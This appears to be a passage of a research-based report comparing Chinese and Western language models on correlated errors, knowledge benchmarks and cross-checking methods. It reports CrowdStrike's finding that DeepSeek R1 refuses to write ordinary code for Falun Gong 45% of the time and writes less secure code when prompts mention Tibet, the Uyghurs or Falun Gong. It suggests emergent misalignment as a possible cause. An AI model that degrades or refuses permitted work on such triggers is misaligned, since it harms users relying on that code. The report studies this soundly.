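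The paper reports a similar result for 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Most questions there had ten options, and agreement on wrong answers was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much different factors add to the agreement:

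| Factor | Helm (percentage points) | Hugging Face (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same base architecture | Not measured | 7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |

On Helm, accuracy had a much larger effect than whether models came from the same company. On Hugging Face, company and architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy, so models from different developers may differ more there.

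The paper's main analysis doesn't separate models by country, but each company's models come from one country, so a large national effect should also raise the measured company effect. The small company effect on Helm is therefore evidence against a large national effect, but only slight evidence, because a national effect would barely change the company effect if the leaderboard included few Chinese models.

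A Google model and one from Writer, an American company, chose the same wrong answer on a suspiciously high 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Comparing wrong answers this way could help identify a Chinese model built on a Western one, or the reverse, without relying on either company's account.

Models also agreed outside exam questions. The researchers had 20 models rate the same job applicants, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants one model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was necessarily an error. All 20 models came from American companies and France's Mistral, so this test can't show whether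 a Chinese model would have chosen differently.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while two that are 50% accurate will do so on 50%. The simplest version of the corrected measure is

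similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two accurate models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. For two models with equal failure rates, this number equals r.

Goel and colleagues improved on this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities a model gives to the options instead of only its final choice. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. The models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

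They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used this measure to compare each model with others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so that models built from one another wouldn't distort the result, though this doesn't remove the effect of distillation between companies. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and models with an unusual architecture were not clearly an exception to it.

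They also found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This weakens the argument that different post-training makes models fail differently. Developers may use similar examples and aim for similar behaviour at this stage, which would make their models more alike.

Neither paper tested lying or reward hacking, but the corrected measure also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model lied. Researchers could apply it to the Shanghai cases by comparing results on each one, although a convincing test would need many more than 40.

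### Less secure code on sensitive subjects

Political training could also produce failures that Western models don't have. The best-known evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. It found that DeepSeek's R1 often wrote code as good as that of leading models, but wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

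CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different wordings of the surrounding details, and ran each combination five times. That came to 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. CrowdStrike scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The flaws included passwords and other secrets written directly into the code, and unsafe handling of user input.

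R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, according to The Hacker News (2025). The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which press reports round up to 50%. The reference to Tibet was irrelevant to the programming task. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

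VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, even though its reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer. A flaw in working code is more dangerous than a refusal because the program may run normally until someone attacks it.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. According to Lawfare, the company suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation. Training R1 to favour the Communist Party's positions may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which makes its other work worse when those words appear.

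The Shanghai experiments make this explanation more plausible, since training models on factual errors in a narrow area made them dishonest on other subjects. However, those experiments did not train models on political positions. *R1dacted* reports evidence against the explanation, as a Qwen model's scores in mathematics and science hardly fell after it was trained to censor questions about Taiwan. But the mathematics questions contained no political words, so the test could have missed an effect like the one CrowdStrike reported.

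The Tibet figure alone is not strong evidence. If CrowdStrike used every wording with all 50 tasks, each wording produced 250 programs. A rate of 27.2% would then mean 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the rate without trigger words. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four of the 120 wordings would be expected to differ this much even if none had any real effect. The similar results for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong are more persuasive than any single figure.

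CrowdStrike cautions that R1 will not write insecure code every time these words appear. SecurityBrief UK quotes the company describing a long-term average and advising businesses to test coding assistants thoroughly in their own environment. CrowdStrike sells security software and benefits when customers worry about insecure code, so independent measurements would be useful.

The comparison with Western models is also incomplete. For the industrial control prompts, Lawfare could only assume that other models "were not as bad". If a Western model also writes worse code when a prompt mentions a persecuted group or a disputed region, political training in China doesn't explain the difference in quality.

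Researchers can repeat the test because R1's weights are public. They would need to add trigger words of similar length and tone that are not sensitive in China, and give Western models the same prompts. They could also test DeepSeek's V3, which shares R1's pretraining but censors less, and Perplexity's retrained version of R1. If the effect were strong in R1 and weak in the other two, DeepSeek's later political training would be the most likely cause.

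## What each group of models knows that the other does not, and how far they can check each other

Chinese models tend to do better on questions about classical Chinese literature, the wording of Chinese statutes and traditional Chinese medicine. Western models have mostly done better on specialist facts in English. The leading models of both groups are close on general knowledge in Chinese, and two models from the same country can differ by more than the two groups do.

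### Short factual questions in Chinese

Researchers at Alibaba built *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first broad test of short factual questions in Chinese. They had a language model write questions from sources such as Wikipedia, then dropped every question that four strong models all answered correctly. People then checked the remaining answers with search engines, which left 3,000 questions with one short answer each. Two of the four models were Chinese and two were American, so the filter shouldn't favour either country.

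They scored the models with

F = 2ca / (c + a)

where c is the share of all questions a model answers correctly and a is the share it gets right among those it attempts. A model that admits it doesn't know loses less than one that guesses wrongly. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, answered 63.8% of all questions correctly and 72.7% of those it attempted, for an F-score of about 68. These are the scores by subject for two leading models from each country:

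| Subject | o1-preview (OpenAI) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese culture | 45.7 | 39.4 | 61.8 | 56.5 |
| Humanities | 69.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| Engineering and technology | 72.4 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 64.9 |
| Life, art and culture | 65.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| Society | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| Natural science | 72.3 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 62.8 |

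All the questions were in Chinese, but Doubao beat o1-preview only on Chinese culture, where it led by 16 points. It trailed in every other category, most of all in "society" and "life, art and culture". Asking in Chinese evidently doesn't put a Chinese model ahead unless the subject is also Chinese.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, separated world facts from local ones more sharply. They treated a subject as general if Wikipedia has articles on it in many languages, and as local if it has an article in only one. A general question asks for the capital of Lombardy. A local one asks which Cantonese opera singer Wu Qianfeng was an apprentice of. The table gives F-scores for the questions in Chinese:

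| Model | Developer | General facts | China-specific facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 96.9 | 52.4 |
| V3 | DeepSeek | 94.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 95.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 88.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 86.5 | 11.8 |

R1 correctly answered more than twice as many of the 96 questions about purely Chinese subjects as GPT-4o, but Qwen did no better than GPT-4o. With so few questions, a gap of a few points could be chance, but R1's lead is far too large for that. R1 and V3 share their pretraining, so part of R1's lead probably comes from reasoning before it answers, or from its later training.

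The Chinese models had no such advantage in other non-Western languages. On local facts, GPT-4o scored 38.4 to R1's 25.3 in Korean, and 38.9 to 25.0 in Arabic. Across all nine languages in the test, GPT-4o led on local facts by nearly seven points. An American user who adds R1 as a checker therefore gains knowledge about China but not about the rest of the non-Western world.

### The same kind of question in 2026

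*DeepSeek-V4* gives newer figures for Chinese SimpleQA and for SimpleQA-Verified, a comparable test in English. Both columns show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | Developer | English questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 46.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 45.3 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 57.9 | 84.4 |
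| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 38.1 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 36.9 | 75.9 |

The three Western models average 55.7% in English, and the three Chinese models average 44.3%. In Chinese, the averages are 79.7% and 78.4%. But Gemini and GPT-5.4, both Western, are 30 points apart in English, so scores differ more by company than by country.

Scores on the Chinese test have risen a lot, but the order has changed little. In 2024 the best American model answered 63.8% correctly and the best Chinese one 61.9%. In the newer figures, the top two models score 85.9% and 84.4%. Some of this rise may come from training on the test questions, which have been online since 2024. In English, DeepSeek has overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI on this measure, while Zhipu and Moonshot remain behind all three Western companies. The newer figures don't divide the Chinese questions by subject, so they don't show whether the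 gap on Chinese culture has closed.

DeepSeek reported these figures itself, with every model on a high reasoning setting. V4-Pro scored only 45.0% in English without reasoning. A correct-answer rate also does not distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know". This may make Anthropic's models look worse, since an older Claude model left 27% of Chinese SimpleQA unanswered while GPT-4o left 1%.

### Culture, law and medicine

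In late 2025, Chinese models still outscored American ones on traditional Chinese culture. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six Chinese and four American models on 629 questions with search switched off. The Chinese models averaged 6.5 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 points higher on filling in blanks and 16.4 points higher on short answers. Multiple choice probably hides some ignorance, because a model can recognise an answer it couldn't have produced.

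Kimi K2 got 24 of the 29 short questions right, and GPT-5.1 got 6 right. When asked for three poems about the winter solstice, GPT-5.1 included "River Snow", which is about winter but not the solstice. But the graders could be strict. They marked Claude wrong on the origin of the imperial calendar because its account was too brief.

In Chinese law, the gap depends on whether a task needs exact wording. *CLaw* (2025) compares how well models recite Chinese statutes. ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.451 and GPT-4o 0.018 on matching word sequences, where 1 is a perfect copy. They scored 0.808 and 0.592 on similarity of meaning. GPT-4o often gave the gist of an article but almost never its exact wording, and a paraphrase can omit a condition that decides a case.

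The two groups are closer on a wider range of legal tasks. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an average of 0.61 over 12 tasks for both DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hunyuan, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for models from ByteDance and Moonshot. On one task that rewarded matching wording, Hunyuan scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.17.

Those are all older models, but newer ones also struggle with open-ended legal questions. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on realistic Chinese cases with vague or missing facts, such as a client who claims to have been "defrauded" when the law would call it illegal fundraising, and none did well. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them Chinese but including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also found open-ended legal questions hard for current models. If a Chinese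 and a Western model both tend to miss the fact that matters in such a case, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Chinese models also lead in traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own theory and licensing exams. *TCM-Eval* (2025) reports exam scores of 79.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained, 74.2% for GPT-4.1, and 56.5% for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model. Size also mattered, as the 7-billion-parameter version of the same Chinese model scored 31.3%.

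Chinese models' lead in traditional medicine shrinks or reverses on some clinical tasks. In *LingLanMedBench* (2026), models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had the best overall averages, but GPT-5 did best at extracting information from medical records and at identifying the right prescription.

Users can't easily see these gaps in knowledge. *TCMQA* (2026) reports that 29 small Chinese and Western models scored from 19% to 78% on traditional medicine exams, and notes that even models with little knowledge of the subject answer in fluent Chinese.

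Chinese models do not always handle regional Chinese speech better than Western ones. *TeochewBench* (2026) compares models' translations from Teochew, a southern Chinese language, into Mandarin and English. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest at 60.6, but Google's Gemma 3 scored 56.4, slightly above Zhipu's GLM-4 (55.8) and far above ByteDance's Seed-OSS (42.5).

The best evidence on everyday office work in Chinese comes from a blind comparison by DeepSeek. People compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 tasks, such as planning a joint promotion for a bubble-tea brand and the Beijing Subway. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time. Part of this reflects style, since DeepSeek says Claude relied too much on short bullet points. None of these tests covers the local and recent information on apps such as Xiaohongshu, where Chinese developers with access to the posts could have their largest advantage.

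### Specialist knowledge in English

The clearest Western lead is in expert facts from English sources. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had GPT-5 write 6,000 difficult questions in six fields. They told the models that it was better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly, and scored them with

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that declines every question gets 0. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, one of the two best results, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer correctly (36%) but guessed much less, and it had the highest index, 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero.

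Western models led every field when the test came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower overall than Llama 3.1 405B, a much older American model.

However, many of the sources were American or British. One sample question asks which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case, which is as much local knowledge as the name of a Cantonese opera singer's teacher. The law results in particular show which models know English-language law, and are little evidence of which would give a tenant in Chengdu better advice.

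On subjects specific to neither country, which group does better can depend on the type of question. *PetroBench* (2026) compares four Chinese and four American models on petroleum engineering and finds no systematic gap. The Chinese models did about 3.6 percentage points better on multiple-choice questions, and the American models did better on short answers that call for analysis. The paper suggests that Chinese textbooks in the training data may explain the Chinese lead, but doesn't test this.

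### How to check one model against another

A user who wants to compare two models can do it in four steps:

1. Ask both the same question in separate, new conversations, without showing either model the other's answer.
2. Break each answer into single claims that are either true or false, such as a date, a name or a legal limit.
3. Mark each claim as agreed, contradicted, or present in only one answer. A refusal counts as no information, never as agreement.
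4. Look up the contradicted and one-sided claims in a source that neither model wrote, such as the statute, the court record or the original paper.

Suppose a worker in Shanghai asks two models how long a probation period may last under a two-year contract, and gets two months from one and three from the other. The worker should check the relevant article of the Labour Contract Law rather than accept the more confident answer or ask a third model, which may share the error. For code or a formal proof, a test can serve the same purpose. DeepSeek counts a formal proof as correct only if a separate checking program accepts it.

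Jiang, Zhu and colleagues found that translating questions into English helps models with general facts, but much less with local ones. It therefore makes sense to use Chinese when asking both models about a Chinese opera singer or a provincial regulation.

Claims that appear in only one answer are easy to overlook because nothing contradicts them. In Pan and Xu's test, a Chinese model described internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall. The third step finds such an omission even if every sentence in the answer agrees with a Western model's answer.

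### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that two models each make 1,000 claims and get 10% of them wrong. When both are wrong about the same claim, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A user looks up every disagreement and trusts every agreement, so the check misses only the errors that the models share word for word:

missed errors = 1,000 × 0.6 × P(both)

With P(both) from the earlier formula for joint failures, the results depend heavily on the correlation r:

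| Correlation r | Both wrong | First model's errors missed | First model's errors caught | Disagreements to look up | Error rate among agreed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 94 | 184 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 33 | 67 | 112 | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 49 | 51 | 69 | 5.3% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured r for a Chinese and a Western model on factual claims. The 60% matches the rate that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. The rate could be lower for open questions, which have many more possible wrong answers, and it may change with r.

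At r = 0, the check misses 6 of the first model's 100 errors, and at r = 0.5 it misses 33. Even at r = 0.5, a claim on which the models agree has a 3.7% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an unchecked claim.

The user also has less to look up when the models are more alike. The models disagree on 184 claims at r = 0, including 90 where only the checker was wrong, and on 69 at r = 0.8. A small number of disagreements can mean that both models are accurate or that they share their mistakes, and the user can't tell which without also looking up some of the claims the models agree on.

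Chinese and American models sometimes fail the same questions. In the test by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, seven of ten models failed a question about the four great tragedies of the Yuan dynasty: all four American models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Baidu's Wenxin. Someone checking GPT-5.1 with Kimi would not have found the correct answer, although the paper doesn't record whether the wrong answers were the same. In another question, about a line of poetry, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Ant Group's Lingguang failed to identify the historical figure. GPT-5.1 answered correctly, so another American model would have been better than DeepSeek for checking Claude.

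### A second model or a second try

The money spent on adding a model could instead pay for more answers from the first model, so a fair test has to compare the two. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) sets out suitable comparisons: a majority vote over five answers from one model, a vote among different models, and a debate among different models. If researchers compare a mixed team only with a single answer from one model, any gain may come from having more answers.

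Asking a model the same question again helps reveal its mistakes when those mistakes vary. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) measures how well disagreement between repeated answers separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were between 0.80 and 0.96 for errors that changed from one attempt to the next, and between 0.34 and 0.55 for errors that stayed the same. The paper calls this gap partly mechanical, because it sorts the errors by the same kind of agreement that it then uses to detect them. Still, if 70 of a model's 100 errors are identical every time, asking it again can reveal at most 30.

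A different model might catch some of those 70. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that methods based on repeated answers were already close to the best such methods could do, and that a second model's answers allowed further improvement. It combines the two signals as

score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within one model + λ × disagreement between models

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the second model gets. This is good evidence for cross-checking in general, but it doesn't establish that the second model should come from another country.

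### Letting the models debate

In a debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which reviews earlier work, finds that debate among copies of one model often fails to beat a simple vote when both use the same amount of computing. Studies report a benefit most consistently when different models debate.

Studies of debates between different models report mixed results. *PACE* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which each turn in a debate went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1. The mixed team beat the average of the two single-model teams in all four kinds of debate, but beat the better of the two in only three. The experiment did not compare the mixed team with repeated answers from one model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixing models usually brought no improvement over the best team of identical models. In one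 comparison both teams scored 72.9, and in another the mixed team scored 61.9 and the best single-model team 62.6.

A likely reason is that models switch to one another's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes debates among copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on hard arithmetic, in which the copies overwhelmingly moved to the majority's answer. Accuracy was 58.6% with debate and 63.0% when each copy reviewed its own work alone. Debate also used about three times as much text. The test was small, with three runs of 100 problems, but it supports having both models answer before either sees the other's answer.

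*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a team with models from both groups, combining Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with small models from Meta, Mistral, Google and the American project OLMo. When the team proposed scientific ideas, debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 compared with voting, but lowered the variety score from 3.41 to 3.29. A second task showed the same pattern. Debate may therefore improve an answer while reducing the differences that made a foreign model worth consulting. However, both tasks were creative and only one of the five models was Chinese, so the results are only indirect evidence about fact-checking.

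It is therefore unclear whether checking Claude with Kimi works better than asking Claude five times. The knowledge tests suggest that Kimi would help with Chinese statutes or poetry, but none of them measured this. A direct experiment would compare three methods on the same claims and with the same budget: asking one strong model repeatedly, adding a second model from the same country, and adding a second model from the other country. It would count the errors each method flags as well as measure the accuracy of the final answers, because a weaker model can make a team's vote less accurate and still be good at flagging errors.

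### Checking answers about Chinese politics

Chinese politics is where a Western checker has the most obvious use, since it often supplies what a Chinese model leaves out. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, with ten questions in each language. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Developer | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 10 | 10 |
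| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 2 | 1 |

A user who checked Kimi's answers against GPT-5.2's would have found a disagreement on nearly every question, but might have found few by checking them against those of Mistral's model. MiniMax M2 did as well as Grok 3, so choosing a Western model does not guarantee a useful check. Ten questions are too few to separate close scores, and on a disputed subject the scores depend on what the test's designers count as a correct answer.

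*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares DeepSeek's answers with those of four Western models on how acceptable various kinds of conduct are. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on Mandarin questions about institutional matters such as corruption and governance. The paper interprets this as a sign of content moderation, though it calls the comparison exploratory.

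Asking in Chinese may therefore reveal the disagreement, but it also makes a Western model more likely to repeat Chinese state text, so agreement in Chinese is weak evidence. A careful user would also ask the Western model political questions in English, and look up any point on which its Chinese and English answers differ.

A Chinese model can also help check a Western one on politics. It will often state Beijing's position more fully. If it agrees with a Western model on a point unfavourable to Beijing, that is fairly strong evidence that the point is true, because its developer had no reason to train it to say so.

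### What search changes

Gaps in training matter less when a model can search the web. In tests by He, Li and colleagues, giving the models retrieved text along with the questions cut the score gap between GPT-4o and a very small Qwen model from 42.4 points to 9.3.

DeepSeek's newer figures suggest a similar effect among leading models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the three Western models averaged 41.4% without tools and the three Chinese models 36.3%. With web search and the ability to run code, the Western average was 52.2% and the Chinese average 50.9%. Kimi K2.6 rose from 36.4% to 54.0%, the best result of the six. Running code may account for part of the gain. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online, the Western models averaged 84.1% and the Chinese models 82.0%.

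Jackson, Keating and colleagues point out that a model still has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. DeepSeek found that letting its model search repeatedly worked better than giving it one set of results, especially for complex questions.

Search can also lead two models to repeat the same error from the same web page, even if they would have given different answers from memory. State-media articles among the results can move a Western model's answer towards a government's position, as Li and Haider's tests on disputed territories showed. A model that searches only the mainland Chinese web won't find pages that censors have removed.

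The first step of the check is therefore more informative with search switched off, when each model relies on what it learned in training. Search is most useful in the last step, when the user needs a document to settle a disagreement. If both models cite pages, it is worth opening the pages to see whether one was copied from the other.
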